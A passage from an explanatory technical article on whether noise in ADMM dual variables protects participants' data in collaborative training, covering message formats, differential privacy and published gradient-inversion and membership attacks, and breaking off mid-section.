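# Can noise in the dual variables of ADMM protect participants' data in collaborative training?

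## What participants exchange when they train together with ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is an optimisation method that splits a large problem into smaller ones and then reconciles the answers. In machine learning, it lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own data, which is called federated or collaborative learning. Each organisation fits its own copy of the model and sends some numbers to the others. In the next round, it corrects its copy using the dual variable, a running record of past disagreement, and the rounds continue until the copies match.

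Suppose five hospitals want to train a classifier that predicts whether a discharged patient will be back within a month, but they aren't allowed to share patient records. With ADMM, each hospital keeps its records and sends out values computed from them in every round. A curious partner or an eavesdropper may be able to work out information about the records from these values. One proposed defence adds random noise to the dual variables, so that what a hospital sends is partly random. Whether this protects the people and institutions that contribute data depends on details of the messages that short descriptions of ADMM often leave unclear.

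### From one loss to five

If the hospitals could pool their records, they would look for the model w (a list of numbers, the weights of the classifier) that makes the total loss as small as possible:

minimise L₁(w) + L₂(w) + L₃(w) + L₄(w) + L₅(w)

Here Lᵢ(w) measures how badly w fits the records of hospital i, usually with a small extra term that discourages extreme weights. ADMM gives every hospital its own copy wᵢ, the local model, and adds the demand that linked hospitals agree:

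minimise L₁(w₁) + … + L₅(w₅), subject to wᵢ = wⱼ for every linked pair

As long as a chain of links joins every hospital to every other, these constraints force all five copies to be equal, and the solution is the same as if the hospitals had pooled their data. *Dynamic Differential Privacy for Distributed Machine Learning over Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2016), which introduced noise in the dual variables of this scheme, expresses each agreement by setting both neighbours' copies equal to a helper vector. This gives two constraints per neighbour, each with its own dual variable, and a cumbersome four-step iteration.

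The cumbersome version collapses to two lines. Zhang, Khalili and Liu (2018), in *Improving the Privacy and Accuracy of ADMM-Based Distributed Algorithms*, set out the algebra. Solving for the helper vector shows that it is the midpoint of the two neighbours' models, provided that all dual variables start at zero. The same zero start keeps the two dual variables of a constraint pair equal in every round, and it gives the duals at the two ends of a link opposite signs. Each hospital can therefore add up its link duals into a single vector λᵢ, and what remains is this:

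wᵢ(t+1) = the w that minimises Lᵢ(w) + 2λᵢ(t)·w + η Σⱼ ‖w − ½(wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))‖²

λᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ(t) + (η/2) Σⱼ (wᵢ(t+1) − wⱼ(t+1))

Here t is the round number, and the sums run over the neighbours j of hospital i. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖·‖² means squared length. The penalty parameter η is a positive number that the hospitals fix in advance.

In the first line, the local minimisation, a hospital balances fitting its own records against staying near the midpoints between its own last model and those of its neighbours, while the term with λᵢ shifts the resulting weights up or down. A large η means small steps. The second line, the dual update, adds the latest disagreement to the running total in λᵢ. If some weight at hospital i has been higher than at its neighbours, the matching entry of λᵢ grows, and the next minimisation pushes that weight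 down. Without this running total, the hospitals would drift towards a compromise in which each model still leaned towards its own hospital's data.

### Two rounds by hand

Two hospitals training a model with a single parameter can illustrate the iteration. The parameter, w, estimates the average length of stay. Patients stayed 2 days on average at hospital 1 and 6 days at hospital 2. Each hospital's loss is half the average squared distance between w and its patients' stays, which up to a constant equals ½(w − 2)² for hospital 1 and ½(w − 6)² for hospital 2. With equal weight for both hospitals, the best joint answer is w = 4.

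We set η = ½ and start all models and duals at zero. Setting the derivative of the first line to zero gives the new local model as ½ × (own average − 2 × own dual + midpoint of the two current models). The dual update becomes λ₁ ← λ₁ + ¼(w₁ − w₂), with the opposite sign for λ₂.

In round one the midpoint and the duals are all zero, so w₁ = ½ × 2 = 1 and w₂ = ½ × 6 = 3. The hospitals exchange these values. The values differ by 2, so λ₁ becomes ¼ × (1 − 3) = −0.5 and λ₂ becomes +0.5.

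In round two the midpoint is 2. Hospital 1 computes ½ × (2 + 1 + 2) = 2.5, where the 1 comes from its negative dual, and hospital 2 computes ½ × (6 − 1 + 2) = 3.5. The duals move to −0.75 and +0.75. A third round would give 3.25 and 3.75. The gap between the models halves each round as they approach 4, and the duals approach −1 and +1. Hospital 1's dual variable keeps its final model at 4, which is twice the average of its own patients.

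### What goes over the wire

In the peer-to-peer form just described, the hospitals send only their local models. In Zhang and Zhu's algorithm, every participant broadcasts its new model to its neighbours and then computes the dual update privately. *Privacy-preserving Distributed Machine Learning via Local Randomization and ADMM Perturbation* (2019) likewise describes machines exchanging only their newly updated classifiers. The term "shared dual variables" is misleading here because participants never send their dual variables to each other.

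It would be just as wrong to treat the dual as a secret. It starts at zero, and every later change is a multiple of differences between broadcast models. Unrolling the second line of the iteration gives

λᵢ(t) = (η/2) × the sum, over all rounds so far and all neighbours j, of (wᵢ − wⱼ)

Anyone who knows η and has heard every broadcast from hospital i and its neighbours since the first round can compute this sum. In the worked example, an eavesdropper who recorded 1 and 3, then 2.5 and 3.5, gets λ₁ = ¼ × (1 − 3) + ¼ × (2.5 − 3.5) = −0.75, the same value that hospital 1 holds.

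How many observers can compute a hospital's dual depends on the network. If all five hospitals communicate with one another, each can compute every dual. In a ring, the dual of hospital 2 depends on the models of hospitals 1, 2 and 3. Hospital 1 doesn't receive hospital 3's model, so it lacks half of the terms, but hospitals 1 and 3 can compute the dual if they combine what they know. *ADMM Based Privacy-preserving Decentralized Optimization* (Zhang, Ahmad and Wang, 2017) uses a separate dual for each link. Before it adds encryption, the two ends of a link hold the same vector with opposite signs, so each neighbour already has the other's dual for that link.

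The software framework *APPFL* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds the recomputation into its protocol to save bandwidth. Ordinary ADMM with a central server requires each client to upload both its local model and its dual variable. In APPFL, the client and the server start from the same values and run the same dual update, so the client uploads only its model and the server still holds every client's dual in every round. *Privacy-preserving Incremental ADMM for Decentralized Consensus Optimization* (2020) treats a variant with much less communication, in which a single token travels from one participant to the next. An eavesdropper on the token can still infer local models, duals and gradients as the number of rounds grows without limit, though after finitely many rounds only to within some error.

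An observer needs the multiplier in front of the sum to compute the dual from the messages. Zhang, Khalili and Liu modify ADMM so that the dual update has its own step size and each participant chooses a penalty parameter and keeps it secret. An observer who knows the step size can still reconstruct the dual, but without the penalty cannot plug it into the conditions for a local minimum to recover the data. Zhang and Zhu's scheme lacks this obstacle because it uses one constant η for everybody.

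Other versions of ADMM send different quantities. In the link-based form, each link carries auxiliary variables, vectors that mix dual and model information, one for each direction. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, use this form because it covers both ADMM and a close relative, the primal-dual method of multipliers or PDMM. Write z(i→j) for the vector that participant i computes and sends to j. The local minimisation uses the vectors that have arrived from the neighbours:

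wᵢ = the w that minimises Lᵢ(w) + Σⱼ ±z(j→i)·w + (c dᵢ/2)‖w‖²

and the message for each neighbour follows from

new z(i→j) = (1 − θ) × old z(i→j) + θ × (z(j→i) ± 2c wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of neighbours participant i has, and c is the penalty parameter in this form, on a different scale from η. The sign is plus at one end of the link and minus at the other. The rule is PDMM when θ = 1 and ADMM when θ = ½. ADMM is considered the averaged version of PDMM because it keeps half of the old value in each update.

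The receiver of z(i→j) has received or computed every term in that last line except wᵢ, so it can solve for wᵢ. An eavesdropper who hears the traffic in both directions can do the same, and Yu and colleagues note that the eavesdropper could then also work out the gradient of the local loss. In their protocol, participants therefore encrypt only the starting values of the auxiliary variables and afterwards send the change in each variable unencrypted. If the starting values are zero, this gives no protection, because the eavesdropper can add up the changes to recover the variables. Large random starting values prevent that recovery and are the basis of a separate defence, subspace perturbation.

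With a central server in the middle, a third arrangement is possible. Cyffers, Bellet and Basu (2023), in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning*, have the server keep the global model g while each participant keeps one auxiliary variable uᵢ. The participant finds the w that minimises Lᵢ(w) + (1/2γ)‖w − (2g − uᵢ)‖², where γ acts as an inverse penalty. It then adds 2s(wᵢ − g) to uᵢ, with s a step size, and sends the server that change alone. The server adds the average change to g. (In the private version each participant mixes Gaussian noise into its change before sending it.)

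With matching settings (c = 1 and θ = ½ for the links, γ = 1 and s = ½ for the server, all starting values zero), the two hospitals produce the same sequence of local models in all three forms, and only the messages differ.

| | Peer-to-peer | Link-based | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What travels | local model | auxiliary variable | change in auxiliary variable |
| Hospital 1 sends, rounds 1 and 2 | 1, then 2.5 | 1, then 1.5 | 1, then 0.5 |
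| Hospital 2 sends, rounds 1 and 2 | 3, then 3.5 | −3, then −4.5 | 3, then 1.5 |
| Local models behind the messages | 1 and 3, then 2.5 and 3.5 | the same | the same |

The server can also undo the encoding. It has g = 2 from the start of the second round, so it can add hospital 1's change of 0.5 to get the hospital's local model, 2.5.

Published server versions also vary considerably in what clients send. In *Communication-Efficient ADMM-based Federated Learning* (2021), each client uploads its model and its dual as two separate vectors. In *FedADMM* (2022), designed for deep networks, each client combines the two into one "augmented model" and sends the difference between successive versions. *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025), a more recent work on deep learning, keeps the same order of steps: each client optimises locally, updates its dual, and then reports to the server. Anyone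 claiming that noise in the duals protects the data has to specify the protocol, because the protocol determines which messages carry the noise.

In the peer-to-peer form, keeping λᵢ local hides little. Dual variable perturbation, which adds fresh noise to the dual before each local minimisation, therefore has to protect data by making the broadcast model random.

### Who might be watching

Five kinds of observer come up in this literature, and they see very different amounts.

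A server receives a message from every participant in a round, which makes it the best-placed single observer. The peer-to-peer and link-based forms have no server. A neighbour sees the messages that arrive on its own links, along with its own data and past models. In the ring of five, hospital 1 receives messages only from hospitals 2 and 5.

Participants collude when they pool what they have received. Yu and colleagues analyse this case by treating any number of "corrupt" participants as one observer. They find that their decentralised protocol has an advantage over a central server, but that this advantage disappears when only one honest participant is left.

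An eavesdropper is an outsider who listens to the hospitals' communication channels. Encryption is the standard remedy, but Yu and colleagues still include the eavesdropper in their model because, they argue, encrypting every message of an iterative algorithm takes substantial resources. Zhang and Zhu make the equally cautious assumption that an adversary can observe every participant's output in every round, as well as the final result.

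The last observer is an outsider who sees only the finished model, such as a company that licenses the classifier. Cyffers and colleagues give a stronger guarantee against this observer than against the server, because the outsider sees the contributions only after averaging. The guarantee depends on which model the hospitals release. In the version of their algorithm for a single trusted data holder, Cyffers and colleagues release only the global model. Publishing the last set of local models would void the guarantee, because those models are computed from the data with no noise added afterwards.

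Zhang, Ahmad and Wang define an honest-but-curious participant as one that follows every step of the protocol but stores whatever it receives and tries to learn about the others from it. A malicious participant may depart from the protocol. It could skip its own noise, or broadcast a model that it never trained, chosen so that a neighbour's next answer reveals more than usual. Zhang, Ahmad and Wang consider only honest-but-curious participants and eavesdroppers, as do Yu and colleagues, so their results do not cover malicious participants.

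### What a guarantee promises

Most of the work on noise in ADMM states its results in terms of differential privacy. The idea is to compare two runs of the same algorithm, one on the real data D and one on a neighbouring dataset D′ that differs in a single unit, such as one patient's record. If an observer could hardly tell from the messages which of the two datasets the algorithm had used, the messages cannot give away much about that unit. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

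Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random noise. The output must include everything the observer sees, which is the full list of messages for an eavesdropper but only the finished model for an outsider.

Suppose δ = 0 and an observer thinks it equally likely that the data contain Mrs Smith's record or some other record in its place. Seeing the output can shift the observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the odds can reach 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. For ε = 0.1, the probability can reach only 52.5%. For ε = 5, the odds can reach 148 to 1, a probability above 99%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. These limits hold even for an observer who already knows every other record in the dataset.

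The second number, δ, allows for rare failures and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen patient's full record would satisfy the definition. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent inferences about patients in general. If the finished classifier shows that patients with heart failure usually come back within the month, an observer learns something about every patient with heart failure, including those who never contributed a record.

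Zhang and Zhu observe that plain ADMM is not differentially private, because it involves no randomness after the starting point. If the average stay at hospital 1 had been 2.2 days, its first message would have been 1.1 instead of 1. An observer trying to decide between the actual average and 2.2 could tell which was correct from that message, so no finite ε satisfies the definition.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one unit can change the message. The sensitivity is the largest distance between h(D) and h(D′) over all neighbouring datasets D and D′, where h is the computation that produces the message. Suppose hospital 1 has 100 patients and no stay can exceed 10 days. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.1 days. The first message is half the average, so its sensitivity is 0.05. A standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve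 with a sharp peak at zero, with an average size equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.05, which is small compared with a message of 1. The framework of Ryu and colleagues offers this kind of noise on the local model, whereas Cyffers and colleagues prefer Gaussian noise. For a real classifier, the sensitivity is harder to calculate, so proofs have to bound it. To do this, Zhang and Zhu assume a strictly convex loss with limited slope and curvature, and feature vectors of length at most 1.

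That calculation covers only the first message. Later rounds use the same patients' data again, so the privacy losses add up over the run, which is called composition.

Under another property, post-processing, anything calculated from a differentially private output without going back to the data satisfies the same guarantee as the output. The dual variables of the peer-to-peer form are a function of the broadcasts, the zero start and η, and only the broadcasts depend on patients. So if the complete set of broadcasts satisfies the definition for some ε, an eavesdropper gains nothing further by reconstructing the duals. The property also applies to the outsider, as long as the finished model can be computed from the protected messages.

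The meaning of a privacy guarantee depends on the unit in which the two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, may differ. *The Local Model*, part of the documentation of the open-source privacy project OpenDP, calls the entity that a guarantee protects the "unit of privacy". Record-level protection lets D and D′ differ in one data point. Zhang and Zhu use it, as do Zhang, Khalili and Liu. Participant-level protection lets them differ in one participant's entire local dataset. Cyffers and colleagues use this version for their server-based and decentralised algorithms and call it user-level privacy.

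At the participant level, hospital 1's whole patient population could change, so the average stay could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 and the first message anywhere between 0 and 5. The sensitivity is therefore 5, which is 100 times the record-level value of 0.05. At ε = 1, the noise would typically be about 5, while the true value of the message is 1. The hospital cannot get participant-level protection by extending a record-level guarantee to all its patients, because a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k records. With ε = 0.1 per record, 100 patients together have ε = 10, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 22,000.

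The right level of protection depends on who contributes the data. Record-level protection is enough for a patient with one record in one hospital, but it protects a patient with forty visits on file much less than the stated ε implies. A hospital that wants to hide its case mix or readmission rate from competitors needs participant-level protection. So does a person whose phone is the participant, because all the data on it is about that person.

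The amount of noise needed also depends on where it is added. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a central model of differential privacy, in which a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise once, from a local model, which requires no trusted curator. The central model needs the least noise, but five hospitals that chose ADMM because they could not agree on a curator cannot use it. Each hospital has to randomise its own messages before sending them.

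## How exchanged models, gradients and dual variables reveal training data

An observer who sees a hospital's messages without added noise can recover patient records in two steps. The observer first uses the messages to compute the gradient of the hospital's loss, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient is a sum of contributions from individual records, so the second step is to separate those contributions, which attackers can do in several ways.

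### From the messages to the gradient

A local minimisation stops where the slope of the whole expression is zero. In the link-based form, the expression consists of the loss, the terms with the auxiliary variables and the penalty term. Setting its derivative to zero gives

∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ ±z(j→i) + c dᵢ wᵢ = 0

where ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) is the gradient of hospital i's loss at its new model. Only this first term involves patients. Moving the others to the right gives

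∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ ±z(j→i) − c dᵢ wᵢ

Yu and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper can compute the entire right-hand side, because the vectors and wᵢ can be read from the traffic, and c and dᵢ are protocol settings.

In the two-hospital example, hospital 1 sent 1 and then 1.5, and hospital 2 sent −3 in the first round. The update rule gives 1.5 = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3 + 2w₁), so w₁ = 2.5. The gradient is then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. For hospital 1's loss, ½(w − 2)², the gradient is the model minus the average stay. The eavesdropper therefore subtracts 0.5 from 2.5 to get the average stay of 2 days, which hospital 1 never sent.

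The peer-to-peer form leaks in the same way:

∇Lᵢ(wᵢ(t+1)) = −2λᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ (2wᵢ(t+1) − wᵢ(t) − wⱼ(t))

An observer who knows η and has followed every broadcast knows every term on the right-hand side. The secret penalty in the scheme of Zhang, Khalili and Liu makes this harder, but it adds only one unknown number per round. The observer still knows the dual and the sum, so the gradient must lie on a known line.

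Having fewer equations than unknowns is weak protection. In the token-passing variant of *Privacy-preserving Incremental ADMM for Decentralized Consensus Optimization*, an eavesdropper on N participants has 2K + 3 equations in 2K + 2N + 2 unknowns after K rounds. The shortfall stays at 2N − 1 however long training lasts, and the eavesdropper gets the missing information at convergence, when the local models equal the token it can read. Randomising the dual updates adds an unknown in every round, so the shortfall keeps growing. This rules out an exact solution but doesn't limit how accurate an estimate can be.

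All of this assumes that the hospital solves its local minimisation exactly, which is rarely practical for a neural network. One shortcut, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe, replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around the old model. The update becomes

new wᵢ = (μwᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) − Σⱼ ±z(j→i)) / (μ + c dᵢ)

with μ setting the curvature of the approximation. An eavesdropper who knows μ can solve this for the gradient too. The shortcut moves the point at which the gradient leaks from the new model to the old one, and the leak is still exact.

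### From the gradient to a record

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting readmission, gives a patient with features x a readmission probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), where y = w·x + b, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Let the label ℓ be 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. For one record, the gradient is (p − ℓ)x for the weights and p − ℓ for the bias.

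Suppose a hospital has a single patient with x = (0.6, 0.8) and label 1, and all weights are zero. Then p = 0.5 and p − ℓ = −0.5, so the weight gradient is (−0.3, −0.4) and the bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.6, 0.8), the patient's record. The negative bias gradient also reveals that the label is 1, since p lies between 0 and 1. The division works for any weights, so the attacker can use any round. If the loss also has a term that penalizes large weights, the attacker first subtracts that term's gradient, which depends only on w.

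Yu and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on a simulated network of 60 participants using the link-based protocol. The recovery needed only the change in the gradient between two rounds, because the unknown factor in front of x cancels there too. The reconstruction error was about the same as when a central server receives the gradients directly.

A second patient makes the division less useful. If this patient has x = (0.2, 0.4) and the label is again 1, the total gradient is (−0.4, −0.6) for the weights and −1 for the bias. The ratio is (0.4, 0.6), the average of the two records. The attacker then has to search for records that fit the gradients from several rounds. With n patients and v features each, there are n(v + 1) unknowns, including the labels. Each round gives v + 1 equations, so n rounds give as many equations as unknowns. This count somewhat overstates what the attacker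 learns, because near convergence the model barely changes and each new set of equations nearly repeats the last.

### Taking a batch apart

The first layer of many neural networks resembles a stack of logistic regressions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input plus a bias, and ReLU, a common rule, then sets negative results to zero. A record that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. So if only one record in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that record, as in the hospital with one patient.

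*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) turns this into a method for whole batches. The attacker recovers each record that is the only one to activate some neuron, computes its contribution to the gradient with its own copy of the network, and subtracts it. This may leave only one record at a neuron that two had activated, so the attacker repeats the procedure. Before each subtraction, the attacker tries every possible label and checks whether the candidate reproduces the observed bias gradient, which separates real records from mixtures.

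A passive attack, in which the observer doesn't interfere with training, recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data. At the same network width, the best earlier passive method could handle batches of at most about 65. The test network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and the attacker saw the gradient from a single step, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The method depends on accurate subtraction, so one false record corrupts every later step.

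Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested gradients sent to a server in ordinary federated learning, not ADMM. An ADMM participant that minimises exactly reveals the gradient of its whole local loss, so the "batch" is its entire dataset. A clinic with 100 patients is within the range of the attack, while a hospital with 10,000 is far outside it. However, ADMM gives the attacker a new gradient of the same records in every round, and a test on one gradient doesn't measure how much the additional gradients help.

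An attacker can often infer the batch size from the gradient. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that a fully connected layer's weight gradient typically has as many independent directions as the batch has records. This holds without noise, but perturbing the gradient can hide the exact batch size.

### Searching for inputs that match

Gradient inversion works on networks without such a convenient first layer. The attacker looks for an input x′ and label ℓ′ whose gradient matches the observed gradient g:

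minimise ‖∇L(w; x′, ℓ′) − g‖² over x′ and ℓ′

The attacker starts from random values, runs them through its copy of the network, and computes the gradient they would have produced. It then changes the values slightly to reduce the mismatch with the gradient the participant shared, and repeats this until the match stops improving. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the attack in 2019. Later versions also use knowledge of what a plausible input looks like. For example, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses an image generator trained on similar pictures to attack vision transformers in which participants train only small added matrices. The paper shows reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16 images, and of faces at 128 × 128 pixels.

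The search is easier if the attacker knows the label. The last layer of a classifier has one set of weights per class. For a single record, the gradient of each set is (p_c − 1)a for the true class and p_c a for every other class, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and a is the vector that the previous layer passes on. Suppose a network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second is correct. The factors in front of a are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, so the true class is the one with the opposite sign. In a batch, contributions from different records overlap, so the signs are no longer enough to identify the labels. For untrained models, the size of each class's gradient still gives an estimate of how often the class occurs.

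Yu and colleagues ran gradient inversion on networks trained with the link-based protocol. Random starting values for the auxiliary variables made the attack less effective than it was against a central server.

### Text from language models

Text is harder to recover than images because an attacker cannot change a word slightly and see whether the match improves. The attacker can instead use the structure of the gradient. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and the gradient of a linear layer is a combination of its input vectors. If the batch contains fewer tokens than a vector has entries, the gradient confines the true vectors to a small subspace that excludes most of the vocabulary.

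An earlier attack, DAGER, tests tokens one by one for membership in the subspace. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust vectors continuously until they lie close to the subspace at several layers, then pick the nearest tokens. They tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, which has about four billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the overlap between recovered and true tokens, where 100 means that all tokens match regardless of order. σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to every entry of the gradient.

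| Passages in the batch | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero at every noise level. The noise therefore stopped DAGER completely but left most of the text exposed to an attack published later. It does work when several passages share a gradient. A score near 20 is weak evidence of a leak, since common words alone produce some overlap. Fine-tuning accuracy on a question-answering task barely fell until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the largest noise in the attack tests, so it seems possible to add more noise with little loss of accuracy. The experiment sets σ directly, and its results can't be converted into a value of ε.

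Recovery depends less on the length of the passages than on their number. With a small amount of noise (σ = 0.00005), the attack scored 91.2 on a single passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a smaller model in which every token can influence every other, it scored 60.3 on 16 passages of 16 tokens without noise and 22.3 at σ = 0.00001. *SOMP* (2026), another text attack on gradients summed over several samples, reports its largest improvements over earlier methods for long sequences and larger batches.

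All these observers follow the protocol. An observer that tampers with the model can extract more, as *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) demonstrates with a poisoned pretrained model. None of these three studies of language models tested ADMM.

### After several local steps

Participants in federated learning often take several gradient steps before sending an update. The server can then compute the difference between the old and new models, which is the sum of the gradients at each step multiplied by the step size. If the steps are small, the gradient hardly changes between them, so dividing the difference by the number of steps and the step size gives a good approximation of the gradient at the old model. With larger steps, the attacker has to reconstruct the intermediate models, which the participant never sent.

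ADMM participants can also take several steps towards the local minimum, in which case the dual and penalty terms add their own gradients to each step. An eavesdropper may know the quantities that determine these gradients, so the difficulty is again that the intermediate steps are hidden. Li and colleagues cite several demonstrations that model differences reveal sensitive data, but they give no recovery rates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi restrict their attack to a single step. The high figures for 2026 therefore apply most directly to exact minimisation, the quadratic shortcut and single steps, and are a poor guide to a participant that runs hundreds of local steps.

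### Checking whether someone took part

Membership inference needs less information than reconstruction. The attacker already has a candidate record, perhaps a particular person's, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. A positive answer reveals that the person was a patient there.

With gradients, the attacker computes the gradient g′ that the candidate would produce and compares it with the observed gradient g. One test measures the angle between them and answers yes if the two point in similar enough directions. Another asks whether subtracting g′ makes g shorter:

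‖g‖² − ‖g − g′‖² > 0, which is the same as 2g·g′ > ‖g′‖²

In the example with two patients, the observed gradient including the bias is (−0.4, −0.6, −1). The true patient (0.6, 0.8) with label 1 has g′ = (−0.3, −0.4, −0.5). This gives 1.72 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so the test correctly gives a positive result. But it also gives a positive result for someone with features (0.5, 0.5) and label 1 who was never a patient there, with 1.5 on the left and 0.375 on the right. The test can't distinguish these similar people because the gradient has only three numbers. A large network gives the attacker many more numbers with which to tell them apart.

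According to Li and colleagues, comparing gradients can identify training examples better than older tests based on the model's loss or confidence. They also warn that many published membership attacks give misleading results that conflict with what differential privacy allows. Yu and colleagues ran both gradient tests on their link-based protocol and found that it leaked less membership information than a central server. Attackers can also infer properties unrelated to the task, such as whether people in the training photos wear glasses when the model only predicts gender.

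### Reaching participants who are not neighbours

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) tests whether a participant that trusts its direct partners, such as a hospital, can rely on mixing to protect its data from participants further away. It examines two methods. In gossip averaging, each node (participant) repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. In decentralised gradient descent, each node takes a gradient step on its own data before averaging its model with those of its neighbours. The attackers follow the protocol and know the network and the averaging weights. El Mrini and colleagues argue that this is realistic because collaborations, such as those between hospitals, are usually public.

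For example, three hospitals connected in a line might have average stays of 2, 6 and 4 days. Hospital 1 is linked only to hospital 2, which gives equal weight to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Hospital 2 first sends its own value, 6. After one round of averaging, it sends (2 + 6 + 4)/3 = 4. Hospital 1 knows the 2 and the 6, so it can calculate hospital 3's value as 3 × 4 − 2 − 6 = 4, although the two never communicated.

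In a larger network, each message an attacker receives gives it one linear equation in the private values, with coefficients that depend only on the averaging weights. The attacker collects these equations in a matrix and solves them by elimination, which recovers some values exactly and others only as sums. Because the coefficients don't depend on the data, anyone who knows the weights can work out before training which nodes are exposed. In random networks, a single attacker typically recovered the values of many nodes beyond its neighbours, and more when the network was denser or several attackers cooperated. In a network of 148 Facebook users, the number of links an attacker had correlated strongly with the number of other users whose values it could reconstruct (rank correlation 0.94). Nodes in the attacker's own community were most at risk.

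Gradient descent is harder to attack because each node's gradient changes from round to round. El Mrini and colleagues treat a node's gradient as a constant plus random variation, remove the attacker's own contributions from the messages, and estimate the constants by least squares. A standard inversion attack then reconstructs training data from the estimated gradients. The least-squares estimate also averages out independent privacy noise, which matters for noisy ADMM too.

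One experiment tested the reconstruction attack on a 15-node network of marriages between Florentine families, with one CIFAR-10 image at each node and a logistic regression model. Most attackers reconstructed a large share of the other nodes' images, except those at the edge of the network. On a line of 31 nodes, an attacker at one end obtained informative reconstructions of images up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network and handwritten digits, reconstructions were accurate up to 26 links away.

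The conditions favoured the attacker. Each node had a single image, and the learning rates were between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so the gradients hardly changed. With larger learning rates, accurate reconstruction became impossible. For logistic regression, the model was already close to convergence when the attack began. On the Florentine network, a reconstruction counted as successful if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 10 decibels, a loose criterion that allows a typical pixel error of almost a third of the full brightness range.

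Although El Mrini and colleagues did not test ADMM, their approach also works in the three-hospital example. With η = ½ and all starting values at zero, hospital 2 broadcasts 2 and then 3 in the peer-to-peer form. Hospital 1 knows that a first broadcast from a hospital with two links is a third of its average, so hospital 2's average is 6 days. The only unknown left in the second broadcast is hospital 3's first model, which works out to 2. Hospital 3 has one link, so its average is twice that, or 4 days. This works because every update is linear in the averages. For a classifier, the equations are nonlinear, and success on gossip averaging doesn't show how well an attacker could solve them.

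Cryptography can hide individual messages by letting a hospital learn only the sum of its neighbours' models. ADMM could run this way, because the local minimisation and the dual update need only that sum. But repeated sums can reveal the individual models, even though the encryption of each sum may be perfect. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) gives the example of three cooperating observers who learn that A + B = 7, A + C = 13 and B + C = 8. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 2A = 12, so A = 6, B = 1 and C = 7.

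In training, the values change between sums, so Dekker and colleagues treat each changed value as a new unknown and look for combinations of sums that isolate one value. In simulated random networks, three cooperating observers with 15 neighbours between them could recover at least one neighbour's value in 11.0% of cases if the values stayed fixed. When the values changed, recovery in the networks where it was possible took an average of 8.8 rounds per observer, far fewer than training usually takes.

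Dekker and colleagues also prove that one observer with at least two neighbours in a fixed network can never isolate a value this way, and that no group can do so in a network without cycles. The proof assumes that the observers know nothing else, including how one value leads to the next. El Mrini and colleagues' line of 31 nodes also has no cycle, but the attacker there succeeded because it knew the averaging rule. It also had only one neighbour, a case that Dekker and colleagues exclude. They did not test ADMM, whose participants all know the update rule, so hospitals could not rely on their guarantee without a new proof.

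## Adding noise to the dual variable: the method and its one-round proof

Dual variable perturbation randomises a hospital's broadcasts by changing the problem the hospital solves in each round. Zhang and Zhu described the method in their 2016 preprint and proved that the broadcast of any single round is differentially private. The journal version is *Dynamic Differential Privacy for ADMM-Based Distributed Classification Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017).

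### One round of the algorithm

The method is for classifiers with two classes. Hospital i has n records, each with a feature vector xₖ and a label yₖ, which is +1 if the patient was readmitted and −1 if not. Its loss is

Lᵢ(w) = (C/n) Σₖ φ(yₖ w·xₖ) + ρR(w)

where φ is the loss on one record, for example φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)) in logistic regression. R is a regulariser that discourages extreme weights, usually ½‖w‖², ρ is its strength, and C is a fixed weight on the data.

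At the start of a round, the hospital has a privacy budget ε for that round. It sets part of the budget aside and keeps the rest for noise:

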